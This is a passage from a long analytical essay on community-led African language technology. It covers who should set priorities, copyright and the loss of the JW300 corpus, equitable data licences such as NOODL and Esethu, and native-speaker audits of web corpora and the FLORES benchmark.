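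*Power to the People?*, by Birhane and colleagues, argues that participation organised by private bodies can't replace democratic politics, in which officials answer to citizens. A minister should therefore have a better claim than a charity or a company such as Microsoft to decide which languages a public health service uses. The strength of that claim depends on the country. Kenyans can vote out a government that neglects their language, but one family has held power in Togo since 1967. Chair also warns that states could use language data to listen in on people, and that favouring some languages could worsen political tensions.

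### The argument in Lagos

The LINGUA Africa partners announced their winners at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos, the conference where Masakhane had started seven years earlier. At a workshop there, participants discussed what is African about African AI. Nigatu (2026), one of the organisers, describes the workshop in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*. The answer might be the researchers' origins, the languages, the place where they meet, or the values that guide the work. Participants named three kinds of values: relationships between people, cultural expression, and putting the community first.

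Nigatu writes that, by those values, merely including African languages in a big data collection is "borderline theatrical". People have to benefit economically and have a say in the purpose of the research. She also thinks the conference's discussion of sovereignty focused too much on data, because foreigners could still control the servers, funding and policies even if Africans owned every recording.

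The participants disagreed about how to change this, with a split between those who wanted private investment and fast growth and those who wanted to go slowly and let communities lead. Some admired China and India for apparently escaping foreign influence over their technology through heavy state investment. Panellists replied that some of that progress had harmed people and the environment. Other participants wanted African researchers to have more time to develop their own approach, or African businesses to replace Western funders.

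Nigatu doesn't mention LINGUA Africa. Her remark is a fair criticism of any programme whose success is measured by the number of languages and hours collected, but a project to give women in Malawi access to justice in Chichewa aims at more than that. The three values are also too general to settle many disputes, since almost any applicant can claim to put the community first. Her economic demand would be easier to check. Even critics of foreign funding find it hard to do without. Nigatu works at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which depends on grants from foundations such as MacArthur and Luminate.

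### What speakers ask for

Adebara and Abdul-Mageed call the alternative "Afrocentric" NLP, in which the needs of African communities determine which tools people build and how they build, test and release them. Their own list of priorities, however, is the judgement of two researchers at a Canadian university, who don't report consulting any community.

Some of their recommendations are outside the power of any grant programme. They want governments to teach African languages for longer than the first few years of primary school and to use them in official business. They also point out that many broadcasters read the news in local languages but archive only the English version, so years of useful text have disappeared. Broadcasters could archive the local-language versions too at little cost.

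They also show that a test can set the wrong goal. When they checked the Yorùbá sentences in Flores-101, a translation benchmark from Facebook, they found 12.4 per cent incorrect tone marks and 5.3 per cent spelling errors. A system that wrote correct Yorùbá would lose points where it didn't match these errors, so engineers who wanted a higher score would have a reason to make its Yorùbá less correct.

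Research on African languages has paid little attention to the people who speak them. Belay and colleagues used AI models to help sort 7,796 sentences in which researchers described their papers' contributions. Just over half described methods, and only 4.3 per cent described new knowledge about people or communities.

Researchers elsewhere have asked speakers more directly. The table combines surveys summarised in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) and *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024).

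| Speakers | People asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Several creoles | 37 | above all, speech transcription and synthetic voices; opinions differed on spelling checkers |
| Mauritian Creole | 144 | on balance, translation and spelling checkers |
| German dialects | 327 | digital assistants that cope with dialect, ahead of translation and spelling checkers |
| Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian | over 1,200 | on balance, translation and spelling checkers |
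| Alsatian | 1,224 | on balance, translation and spelling checkers |

Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022), in *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, ran the smallest of these surveys, with 37 people, and also talked to experts on creoles. They found that communities with seemingly similar languages wanted different things, and that some tools English speakers take for granted were unwelcome. Many creoles have no standard spelling, so a spelling checker would have to treat one way of writing as correct. People who rarely write their creole would also have little use for tools that handle text. But the 37 people were spread over several languages, with only a handful for each, too few to show what any one community wants.

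They also found that people who spoke the prestigious local language well were less interested in technology for their creole. If the same is true in Africa, graduates fluent in English or French will tend to underestimate how much other people want these tools. Masakhane's members are an exception, since most have had some higher education and care enough about their languages to work on them unpaid. Their enthusiasm may have more to do with pride or scientific interest than with needing a tool to talk to a doctor.

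Mauritius is the only African country that clearly appears in the table, and its creole is not typical of African languages. Results from Brittany or Bavaria, where nearly everyone reads French or German, are weak evidence about Kano. Indonesia, with its hundreds of local languages, would be a closer comparison, and researchers there have surveyed the whole country. A similar survey in Nigeria or Tanzania would cost little compared with 25,000 hours of recordings. Interviewers would have to work face to face or by phone, in the local languages, because an online form in English would miss the people whose answers matter most.

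Such a survey would still be consultation, since the sponsors could ignore the results. People also find it hard to judge a tool they have never used. They might show little interest in a voice assistant and then use it daily, or ask for a translation tool and stop using it after its first bad mistake.

### Whom an online community represents

Masakhane's members are people with an internet connection, some spare time and enough English to follow the discussion, and they have never claimed to represent all speakers of African languages. According to *Power to the People?*, organisers who invite people to take part usually leave out the worst off, including those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. A group that meets on Slack can hardly avoid this. Some members may also be among the many educated Africans who can't read or write their own languages.

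A Hausa-speaking engineer can judge whether a translation sounds natural without anyone's permission. She knows less about whether farmers near Katsina would rather have crop prices or weather warnings, and being Hausa gives her no authority to decide for them. Masakhane's claim is strongest when its members correct outsiders' mistakes or choose their own research, and much weaker when funders treat the Hub's approval as the approval of a billion people.

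Older authorities are not obviously better placed to set a project's goals. Chair told the AI Now Institute that collectors usually need permission from a chief or village headman, and that in some places custom keeps women from taking part. She wants officially recognised language councils to have a role, but many small languages have no such council. Some speakers do not want their language digitised. Chair describes families in which the young want to record it because it connects them to their relatives, while the elders reply "absolutely not". She thinks collectors should record and respect such a refusal, but she says "I don't have the answer" to the conflict between people who want their language digitised and people who refuse. She and her colleagues often ask themselves who owns a language and who can give them permission to use it.

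## Who owns African language data and who is paid for it

Copyright law answers part of the question of who owns African language data. Although nobody owns a language, recordings of it are usually under copyright. *The NOODL license*, a talk Melissa Omino gave in Johannesburg in February 2025, explains that the copyright generally goes to whoever makes the recording. Omino heads CIPIT, a research centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. If a woman in Siaya tells a story in Dholuo to a university's researchers, the university can decide who may copy the recording, unless it has promised otherwise to her or to the foundation funding the work.

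Many African projects then publish their data under an open licence, which gives everyone the same permission in advance. A student in Kisumu can build on recordings she could never have afforded to make, but a company in California can also use them without paying, and will probably finish its product before she does. Few people dispute either point, but they disagree about which matters more and whether a different licence could charge the company without shutting out the student.

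### How Masakhane lost JW300

JW300, the corpus behind Masakhane's early translation models, came from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Hutchinson (2024) points out in *Modeling the Sacred* that most of the text came from two magazines, *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*, though later accounts often describe the corpus as a collection of Bible translations.

Masakhane eventually asked CIPIT whether it could use the corpus. The lawyers found that the website's copyright notice expressly excluded text and data mining (automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material), and they told Masakhane to stop using the corpus. *Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing*, a case study, dates this check to 2023. Masakhane then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused. Masakhane had to abandon ongoing translation projects and could no longer share models trained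 on the corpus. Omino recalls that the researchers asked how an American organisation could own text in languages from all over Africa, and that he replied, "well, that's how the law works."

Van Gassen (2026) reports in *Open but Incompatible* that OPUS, the public archive that distributed JW300, removed the corpus after a legal audit confirmed that it broke the website's terms. Some people may have had doubts well before 2023. In March 2021 a competitor in a Yorùbá translation contest asked whether JW300 was allowed, since another contest in the same African series, on Malawian news, had barred it (AkashPB, forum post, *JW300 usage allowed ?*). The organisers of the Malawian contest may have barred it for reasons unrelated to the website's terms.

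The outcome depended partly on where the researchers worked. European Union law lets research organisations mine text for scientific purposes even if a website's terms forbid it. In the United States, Masakhane might have relied on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Most African countries have no clear equivalent, so a volunteer in Nairobi took a legal risk that a colleague at a German university might have avoided. Removing JW300 from OPUS didn't remove the magazines from the web, and Hutchinson reports that an early version of MADLAD-400, Google's collection of web text, contained significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37 languages.

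### What open licences allow

The experience gave Masakhane's members another reason to collect their own data and to state clearly how others could use it. Most African projects use licences from Creative Commons, an American charity. Under CC0, owners give up all their rights, as far as the law permits. CC BY lets anyone copy, change or sell the material as long as they credit its creators. CC BY-SA also requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. Adding "NC" to a licence rules out commercial use.

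Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, list the licences of four Masakhane projects. Three, including MasakhaNER and a collection of translated research papers, used CC BY, and the fourth, MakerereNLP, used CC BY-SA. A company can therefore train a commercial product on the MasakhaNER data and owe the annotators only credit. If it published an improved version of the MakerereNLP dataset, it would also have to release that version under the same terms, though it could avoid this by keeping that version private.

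Some teams are content with these terms. *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023) released its data on Nko, a written form of West Africa's Manding languages, under CC BY-SA with no restrictions by region. Other teams have little choice because, according to Omino, many funders' contracts require CC0. Creative Commons acknowledged in February 2026 that funders often insist on CC BY or CC0, and that its licences "cannot prevent extractive reuse once content is made open".

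Costa-jussà and colleagues on Meta's translation team distinguish access to low-resource language data from ownership of it. They write that the data ultimately belongs to the speakers, even when Meta uses it. The sentiment is generous, but it gives a Luganda speaker no way to refuse a use of the data or ask for money.

### Equal terms for unequal users

Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, and Omino think the problem is that everyone gets the same terms. They tell a story about four friends: a video-maker whose laptop keeps autocorrecting her Setswana into English, a linguist, a translator, and Masana, a data scientist who runs a start-up. The friends and their colleagues in five countries spend months labelling text in 20 African languages, using their own money and a grant. The funder releases the work under CC0. Soon afterwards, a global technology company uses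 it to build a translation tool and charges more than local schools, community centres or Masana's start-up can afford. Some of the people who contributed their language feel betrayed.

Okorie and Omino based the story on years of conversations with African researchers, but they don't name a real company or product. The story also leaves Masana with the data, so she could build a cheaper tool herself. They reply that the company will be selling while she is still writing grant proposals. Omino adds that companies go first to governments, which are the biggest customers. A start-up that loses the ministry of health may not find another client large enough to keep it going.

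However, charging the company for the data wouldn't necessarily help the schools, because the company might pass the cost on to them or leave the language out. Okorie and Omino's remedy would do more for Masana's business than for a head teacher who wants an affordable translator.

Okorie and Omino draw the principle behind their proposal from a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Copyright law required permission to convert a book into a format that blind people could read, and the court held that this rule could not apply as if blind and sighted readers were in the same position. Okorie and Omino argue that it is a similar mistake for a licence to give a student in Nairobi and a multinational the same permission. The comparison is helpful but limited, because the court removed a barrier for people who were worse off, whereas Okorie and Omino want to add one for those who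 are better off. They argue that removing more barriers would mainly help the multinational.

### Te Hiku Media's guardianship

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand, had already reached much the same conclusion. It builds speech tools for the Māori language and publishes them under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. In the licence, Te Hiku Media recognises the value of public data but says that most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from it, because colonisation held back their ability to develop and innovate. It writes that by simply opening everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

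The licence has a separate version for each of several products, and Te Hiku Media remains the guardian, or *kaitiaki*, in all of them. The version for its apps extends this guardianship to data that users share. The version for Papa Reo, a service that lets other people's software use Te Hiku Media's models, forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (Kukutai, 2024). Without the ban on corpora, a company could put thousands of hours of Māori radio through the speech recogniser and train a rival model on the transcripts.

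Te Hiku Media describes the licence as a living document that will change when necessary. This suits an organisation still working out what to protect, but developers can't be sure what next year's terms will be. Its staff also need time to judge requests. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023), Te Hiku Media explains that its small team can't answer them all and puts Indigenous communities first. According to Digital.govt.nz, a New Zealand government laboratory has nevertheless adopted the licence, with permission, as the default for Māori cultural content developed with the laboratory.

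The arrangement works because one trusted organisation looks after its own tools for one language. African researchers work on dozens of languages and want strangers to use their data, so they needed terms that didn't require people to ask permission first.

### NOODL and its two tiers

Okorie, Omino and their colleagues launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar in September 2024. "Nwulite Obodo" means roughly "building the community" in Igbo. The licence is a single document with different terms for users in richer and poorer countries.

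The better terms go to people in developing countries, which *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains are all those the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, they may use, change and share the data within developing countries without paying, but they must credit its creators, release any adapted version on the same or similar terms, and check where a recipient lives before sending the data to a richer country.

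Users in high-income countries have to pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before using the data. The data's owners decide what to ask for, which might be computing time, training or a share in developing the product. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, but can recover it by fixing the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes too rich to qualify, its users have five years to adjust.

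The rule on selling products is much less clear. According to Okorie and Omino, users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries. A start-up in Kisumu therefore couldn't sell a Dholuo app to its own community in Kenya, which seems to defeat the purpose. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. In her Johannesburg talk, Omino described three tiers instead of two: African developers get the data under CC0, other developing countries get it under a Creative Commons licence, and big technology companies negotiate. The start-up would have to pay a lawyer to find out which account is right, an expense that standard licences are meant to avoid.

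CIPIT also defines the main recipient as both a citizen and a resident of a developing country, although the term can cover other people. A Kenyan doctoral student in Germany would therefore seem to need special treatment. Many Masakhane researchers are in a similar position.

### Esethu's fee for foreign companies

Lelapa AI, the South African company that grew out of Masakhane, wanted a licence with a narrower preference for Africa, so it worked with the transcription company Way With Words on one called Esethu. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence's terms and the first dataset to use them, 10 hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight paid speakers.

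Researchers anywhere can use the recordings for free under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires them to share adapted versions on the same terms. Anyone who wants to use the data commercially has to request a separate licence and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

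Under the commercial agreement, one of the two parties receives all the proceeds and must spend them on more isiXhosa datasets or, if both parties agree, on other African languages. Speakers get no direct share of the fees, but they benefit if the money pays them or other speakers to make more recordings. Rajab and colleagues write that the community keeps ownership, but the extracts they publish leave decisions to the two parties and mention no vote or veto for speakers.

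The next table compares what two companies would have to do before selling an app built on a Dholuo dataset. The description of NOODL follows its designers' article.

| Licence | A start-up in Nairobi | A company in California |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | nothing | nothing |
| CC BY | give credit | give credit |
| CC BY-SA | give credit, and share any adapted dataset it publishes | the same |
| NOODL | give credit, share adapted data on the same terms, and sell only outside developing countries | give credit, share adapted data on the same terms, and first pay or provide a benefit |
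| Esethu | get a commercial licence, free of charge | get a commercial licence and pay for it |

### Who has used the new licences

According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, Maseno University in western Kenya became the first to adopt the NOODL licence in 2025, for a collection of Dholuo speech. Lilian Wanzare, who led the work, held workshops where people who had helped create the dataset discussed how to share it, and they chose the licence. This gave them more say than contributors usually get, but the recordings already had a purpose when they chose the terms, and other Dholuo speakers, of whom there are about five million, did not take part.

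At least three datasets had been released under NOODL by April 2026, although Tarkowski wrote that month that it was still "a single license applied to a single dataset". In October 2025, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues used it to release lists of technical terms in South Africa's official languages, described in *Mafoko Companion Dataset for Mafoko Open Multilingual Terminologies Paper*. Vukosi Marivate had helped to develop the licence, so this was not quite an independent endorsement. The terms came from government and university lists, which makes it harder to say which community should receive any benefits.

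The other dataset, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), is on Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can set their own conditions for sharing. It contains over 350 short clips from four radio stations in northern Uganda. The clips are all in English so far, but Amara Hub plans to add Acholi, Lango and other local languages. The broadcasters still own the original audio, and Amara Hub says any fees cover its own costs.

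The licences have influenced other projects. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a large collection of South African speech, cites NOODL and Esethu as examples of a new approach, and argues that anyone publishing a dataset should name a licence and also explain how the community will benefit. But no project using NOODL reports receiving a royalty, computing time or anything else from a user in a rich country. Tarkowski considers the benefit-sharing terms underdeveloped and wants more examples of how they would work.

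### From 10 hours to 893

Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees from Esethu could expand the isiXhosa dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. In their projection, monthly revenue starts at 1 per cent of the cost of creating the first dataset and grows by 20 per cent each quarter, and all of it goes into new recordings. The table shows the year's figures, assuming each new hour costs as much as one of the first ten.

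| Quarter | Monthly revenue, as a share of creation cost | Revenue for the quarter | New speech it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 3.00% | 0.30 hours |
| 2 | 1.20% | 3.60% | 0.36 hours |
| 3 | 1.44% | 4.32% | 0.43 hours |
| 4 | 1.73% | 5.18% | 0.52 hours |
| Year | | 16.10% | 1.61 hours |

The dataset would therefore grow to 11.6 hours. If the first 10 hours cost $10,000, fees would bring in $100 in the first month and about $1,610 over the year. At the same rate, the missing 883 hours would cost $883,000, nearly 550 times the year's fees.

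The projection still fails under more generous assumptions. The total would be 11.7 hours if revenue also rose in proportion to the size of the dataset, and 14 hours if revenue grew by 20 per cent every month instead of every quarter. Even if the first month's fees equalled the entire creation cost, a hundred times the stated amount, the same quarterly growth would produce only 171 hours.

A graph in the paper adds milestones but no further income. It shows 100 speakers and a full-time transcriber in April, 300 speakers and two transcribers in July, and finally 700 speakers and up to four transcribers. In the $10,000 example, monthly fees never exceed $173, which would not pay even one transcriber. The 893 hours may have been calculated from the number of speakers. The first eight people recorded an hour and a quarter each, and at that rate 700 people would record 875 hours. Rajab and colleagues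 also describe the growth as "approximately 50fold", although growth from 10 hours to 893 is about 89-fold.

The appendix contains the licence and extracts from the commercial agreement. It gives no prices, number of customers or cost per hour that would close the gap, and Rajab and colleagues don't report any revenue. Their reinvestment rule would still be useful if a foreign company did pay, because it stops the two parties from keeping the money, but until then somebody else has to pay isiXhosa speakers to record.

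### Whether the terms would hold in court

A licence can only set conditions on rights that the licensor holds. Copyright protects a recording or an original text, but generally not facts, single words or the Dholuo language. Okorie and Omino acknowledge a long debate over whether datasets contain any property to license, but reply that an owner can also rely on contracts, confidentiality and technical locks. A more basic problem for communities is that an outsider often owns the copyright. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes how this hindered an earlier attempt, begun in 2008, to write licences for Indigenous cultural material.

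A company might also be able to use the data without a licence. The conditions of a Creative Commons licence don't apply to uses that copyright law already allows. If training a model on a recording is fair use in the United States, an American company can ignore the licence's ban on commercial use unless a contract also binds it. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. A court might treat a company that used a Dholuo corpus to compete with the people who made it more like ROSS, but the appeals court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

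Owners could protect their data by making everyone accept a contract before downloading it. The Jehovah's Witnesses' website tried to prevent data mining the same way, and African researchers thought it unfair when they lost JW300 as a result. They can reasonably want both freedom to mine other people's text and control over their own, but a broad exception to copyright would help Google as well as Masakhane. In a narrower proposal, *Copyright, Data Mining and Developing Models for South African Natural Language Processing* (Okorie, 2023) argues that researchers at public institutions shouldn't need a copyright licence to mine material that public bodies hold, and that they should share the results openly "with reasonable safeguards". Such a law wouldn't allow a private company to mine a community's recordings.

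Even a clear breach would be hard to prove. Once a company has trained a model on thousands of datasets, an outsider can rarely tell whether one of them was the Dholuo corpus. Okorie and Omino concede that owners may be unable to trace people who break their terms, let alone sue them. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for all AI developers. For now, the licences will probably work best with companies that care about their reputation or have cautious lawyers.

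### Licences that don't mix

Every new licence also makes it harder to combine datasets, which matters most when each one is small. Suppose a student in Kampala wants to publish a speech corpus that combines a CC BY-SA collection with a CC BY-NC one. The first licence requires her to allow commercial use of the combined corpus and the second forbids it, so she can't publish it legally. Van Gassen examined more than twenty families of corpora used in African NLP and found this conflict and others. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, was labelled CC BY but contained a clause against adapted versions, which rules out even splitting the text into words and labelling them. Google presents WAXAL, its African speech collection, as CC BY, but the download page contradicts that.

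The confusion is widespread. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, a student project at the University of Pretoria, Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) scored 249 African projects on criteria such as how clear the licence was and whether anyone had checked the copyright. They rated 144 as a medium legal risk. The scoring was simple, but it supports Okorie's impression from a workshop, quoted by Tarkowski, that many people in the field used open licences without fully understanding them.

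Okorie and Omino accept that another licence adds to the confusion, but don't think this justifies leaving an unfair system in place. They propose better guidance and tools to check which licences are compatible. Those would help the student find the conflict earlier, though she still couldn't publish her corpus.

### Who counts as poor, and who as African

At the talk in Johannesburg, the host remarked that NOODL "discriminates" between users. Omino replied that the licence tries to make competition fair, and asked why people expect data from the poorest countries to be free when rich countries guard their own assets so fiercely. Creative Commons once offered a licence that favoured poorer countries, *Developing Nations 2.0*, but retired it in 2007.

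The more practical objection is that the tests pick out the wrong people. When Tarkowski wrote, China was still below the World Bank's high-income line, so NOODL would have given Alibaba the same terms as a student in Malawi, while a small Greek charity would have had to offer something in return. If China had crossed the line the next day, its companies would still have had five years before they had to do the same.

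Esethu excludes Alibaba from the free terms but has its own odd results. Safaricom would presumably pay nothing because its headquarters are in Nairobi, though foreign investors have owned most of its shares, while a start-up in Bolivia would have to pay. A test based on a company's revenue would better match the critics' concerns, but someone would have to check accounts, and a multinational could apply through a small subsidiary. Okorie and Omino are open to other tests, including different terms for different sectors.

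### Who can sign for a language

A licence on a dataset doesn't give its owner control of the language. If Maseno's price is too high, a company can pay a hundred other Dholuo speakers to make new recordings. This stops any community from charging much more for a dataset than it would cost to make another, but it also means that one university can't sell access to Dholuo on behalf of everyone who speaks it.

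The people who make a dataset can also disagree about its price. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright, Innovation, and Access*, studied Masakhane, Ghana NLP and Kencorpus, a project on Kenyan languages, and stress that African groups often have conflicting interests. A researcher may want as many people as possible to use and cite a corpus, while a speaker may prefer a fee. NOODL comes with a "split sheet" on which contributors record who did what and agree on percentages before they begin. This could prevent disputes among contributors, but it can't settle how much of a royalty belongs to the rest of the community that taught them the language.

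In Namibia, Wilhelmina Nekoto and other Masakhane members worked with Oshiwambo speakers to create more than 5,000 sentences in the Oshindonga dialect, with English translations. They described the work in 2022 but didn't release the sentences because, according to Rajab and colleagues, there was no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made them. Withholding the data kept it from companies, but also from any student in Windhoek who wanted to build an Oshindonga translator. Three of the researchers later helped to write the Esethu paper.

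*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for a translation test in Oshindonga and the closely related Oshikwanyama, takes the opposite approach. Its creators chose the CC BY licence as an "anti-extraction posture", because companies have often used work on small languages without crediting anyone. They take source sentences from conversations with an AI system, using no more than three from any one person, then remove personal details and rewrite them in English. Two translators, Kaarina Shoozi and Elizabeth Hamukwaya, translate the sentences into Oshiwambo and are paid market rates for professional work in Namibia. Under the licence, companies that profit from the translations must credit the translators but can use their work without paying them again.

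## Whether community-led work produces better tools

A project can pay speakers well, let them choose the licence and still build a poor translator. But people who favour community-led work usually believe that it makes better tools as well as fairer ones. They say that speakers notice mistakes outsiders miss, that a small, carefully made dataset can be more useful than a huge one scraped from the web, and that people are more likely to use a tool their own community made. The evidence is good that speakers notice mistakes and mixed on small datasets, and hardly anyone has measured how much people use the tools.

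### Text that nobody had read

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked five large public collections of web text that developers were using to train multilingual models. Most of the researchers worked at Google or belonged to Masakhane. With 51 volunteers, they sampled up to 100 lines for each language and judged whether each line was in that language and, for parallel corpora, whether its two halves meant the same thing. They covered 205 corpora, each consisting of one language's share of one collection. In 87 corpora, less than half the sample was usable, and in 15, no sampled line was correct.

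| Collection | Languages checked | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by amount of text | Languages under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (parallel) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (parallel) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (parallel) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The two averages help explain why so few people had complained. English makes up 36 per cent of mC4 and is nearly perfect, so anyone who opened the collection at random would probably have been satisfied. The developers had also tested these collections mainly on bigger languages. The worst languages included several African ones, such as Bambara, Luganda, Lingala, Wolof and Northern Sotho. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.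 The volunteers deliberately included the smallest languages in each collection, so the averages are probably worse than a full check would give.

Some of the errors could teach a model to change facts when it translates, if it learns from enough of them. In one pair, the English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while the Dutch sentence named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

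Kreutzer and colleagues concluded from their audit that people who don't know a language well can still catch many errors in text in that language, although the audit is often useful to those arguing for native speakers. For ten languages in CCAligned, they had such a person repeat a speaker's ratings, using dictionaries and web searches if necessary. The two agreed on whether a line was right or wrong 79 per cent of the time overall, with 96 per cent agreement for Bambara and 72 per cent for Yorùbá. Some errors, such as a list of product codes, are obvious without knowing Yorùbá. But when the checkers had to sort the Yorùbá lines into six categories, such as a wrong translation or a correct but very short one, agreement fell to 41 per cent.

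Outsiders could therefore have found the worst data in an afternoon if they had looked. The finer judgements require speakers, who also have more reason to look. Software wasn't a good substitute for either. A language filter raised the share of correct Lingala lines from 8 to 80 per cent, but it also removed half of the correct lines.

### Correcting Facebook's test sentences

Kreutzer and colleagues compared their findings with translation scores on FLORES, the Facebook benchmark, which they called "trusted". Adebara and Abdul-Mageed later found errors in its Yorùbá translations. FLORES consists of English sentences from Wikipedia and related sites, with human translations into each language. It has 997 sentences for developing a system and 1,012 for testing it. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native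 speakers check the translations into four languages against the English and correct them. The speakers were volunteers with degrees or other study in computing or linguistics.

| Language | Development sentences changed | Test sentences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63%) | 70 (7%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19%) | 226 (22%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (7%) | 62 (6%) |
| Xitsonga | not reported | 83 (8%) |

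Some of the mistakes were serious. The Hausa translator had turned the American organisation Planned Parenthood into "planned parents", and business suits into clothes of a single colour. In the isiZulu translation, a protest moving up Whitehall, the London street, went to a white wall instead. The isiZulu sentences also used three different names for January. Several odd word choices in Hausa matched Google Translate's output, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that somebody had used machine translation. If so, a translation system would have scored higher for making the same mistakes as Google's.

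This is better evidence than the web audit that involving speakers helps, because a person with a dictionary would have missed many of these errors. But Facebook had also hired translators, and language specialists had checked a fifth of the sentences in the version that included Hausa, so knowing the language was evidently not enough. The people who found the mistakes did research on these languages and would have to use the benchmark themselves, which gave them a reason to be careful that someone paid by the sentence may not have had.

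The corrections also depended on who made them. One half of the Hausa translation is unlikely to have been nine times as faulty as the other. In the sentences they changed, reviewers made 40 edits per 100 words in the Hausa test set and only 19 in the development set. Perhaps one reviewer fixed every missing accent or special letter while another changed only sentences that were badly wrong. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report having a second person review the same sentences, a check that Masakhane's annotators did use for names in the news.

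Some corrections impose a formal standard. The reviewers preferred *tsela ya maoto* to *pabamente*, a Northern Sotho borrowing of "pavement", and replaced *colleje* with the standard spelling *kholetšhe*. Speakers can also make mistakes. A table in the paper labels the Northern Sotho for "I know them" as Xitsonga, and the Xitsonga as Northern Sotho. The team did not rerun any translation systems on the corrected sentences, so the paper doesn't show whether the corrections change which system performs best.

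### Careful data against more data

In an early comparison, carefully selected text produced clearly better results than scraped text. In 2019, programs often represented a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings had similar lists. In *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, Alabi and Amponsah-Kaakyire (2019) compared ready-made Yorùbá and Twi embeddings, trained on scraped text, with embeddings they trained on text they had selected. They translated a standard English test of 353 word pairs, such as "tiger" and "cat", and measured how well each set of embeddings matched people's ratings of how closely the words were related, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

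The scraped embeddings for English scored 0.67 with Wikipedia alone and 0.78 once web pages from Common Crawl were added. For Yorùbá, adding the web pages lowered the score from 0.14 to 0.07. Selected text raised the Yorùbá score to 0.39 and the Twi score from 0.14 to 0.44, according to *Natural language processing for African languages*, the thesis of David Adelani, who took part in the study. These were large improvements, but both scores were still far below the English one. The team had also adapted the method to each language, for instance in how it handled Yorùbá's tone marks, so better text does not explain the whole improvement. Choosing good text also needed local judgement, as Yorùbá speakers rated the JW300 corpus highly, while Twi speakers found their part of it noisy.

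Embeddings of this kind are now outdated. So is most of *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022), but its main result remains valid. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues took large models already trained on many languages and trained them further on a few thousand carefully translated news sentences in each African language. This worked better than the other methods they tried, even for languages missing from the models' original training. It also helped models trained only on religious text to translate news.

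The result is weaker evidence for the value of small corpora than the title suggests. A few thousand sentences help this much only when the model has already been trained, at great expense, on billions of others, most of them scraped. The small corpus adapts a capable model to a particular language, as the Luganda pairs do in cross-lingual transfer. A model trained only on the same sentences would have performed about as well as Masakhane's weakest early translators.

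Kreutzer and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the quality and quantity of text each matter. For 21 languages, they compared their audit results with the scores of a Facebook model trained on similar web text and translating into English. The translation score had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines and 0.66 with the size of the corpus. The correlation was strongest, at 0.73, for the estimated number of good sentences, which combines the two. Twenty-one languages are too few to give the exact figures much weight, but a developer who doubled the quality of a corpus by discarding most of its good sentences would probably be making a mistake.

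Speakers can also improve web scraping. Before Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl, Data Science for Social Impact, the Pretoria laboratory behind AfirkaLLM, asked people to suggest websites in African languages. Eighty-five contributors in 19 countries chose 700 starting addresses in 34 languages. The laboratory says these led the crawler to 15,561 websites and added 343,000 pages in African languages. Compared with the previous crawl, the number of pages rose by 279 per cent in Setswana, 259 per cent in Sango and 160 per cent in Luganda. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, and there was no comparison group of languages without contributors to show how much.

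The laboratory then accepted a page only if two language detectors agreed. They confirmed 109,062 of the 892,000 shortlisted pages, or about one in eight. Five languages account for two thirds of the text, and the project's experiments concern how to train on such an uneven collection. Finding more Setswana pages is a gain, but it doesn't by itself show that a model writes better Setswana.

### Ten hours of speech and three thousand

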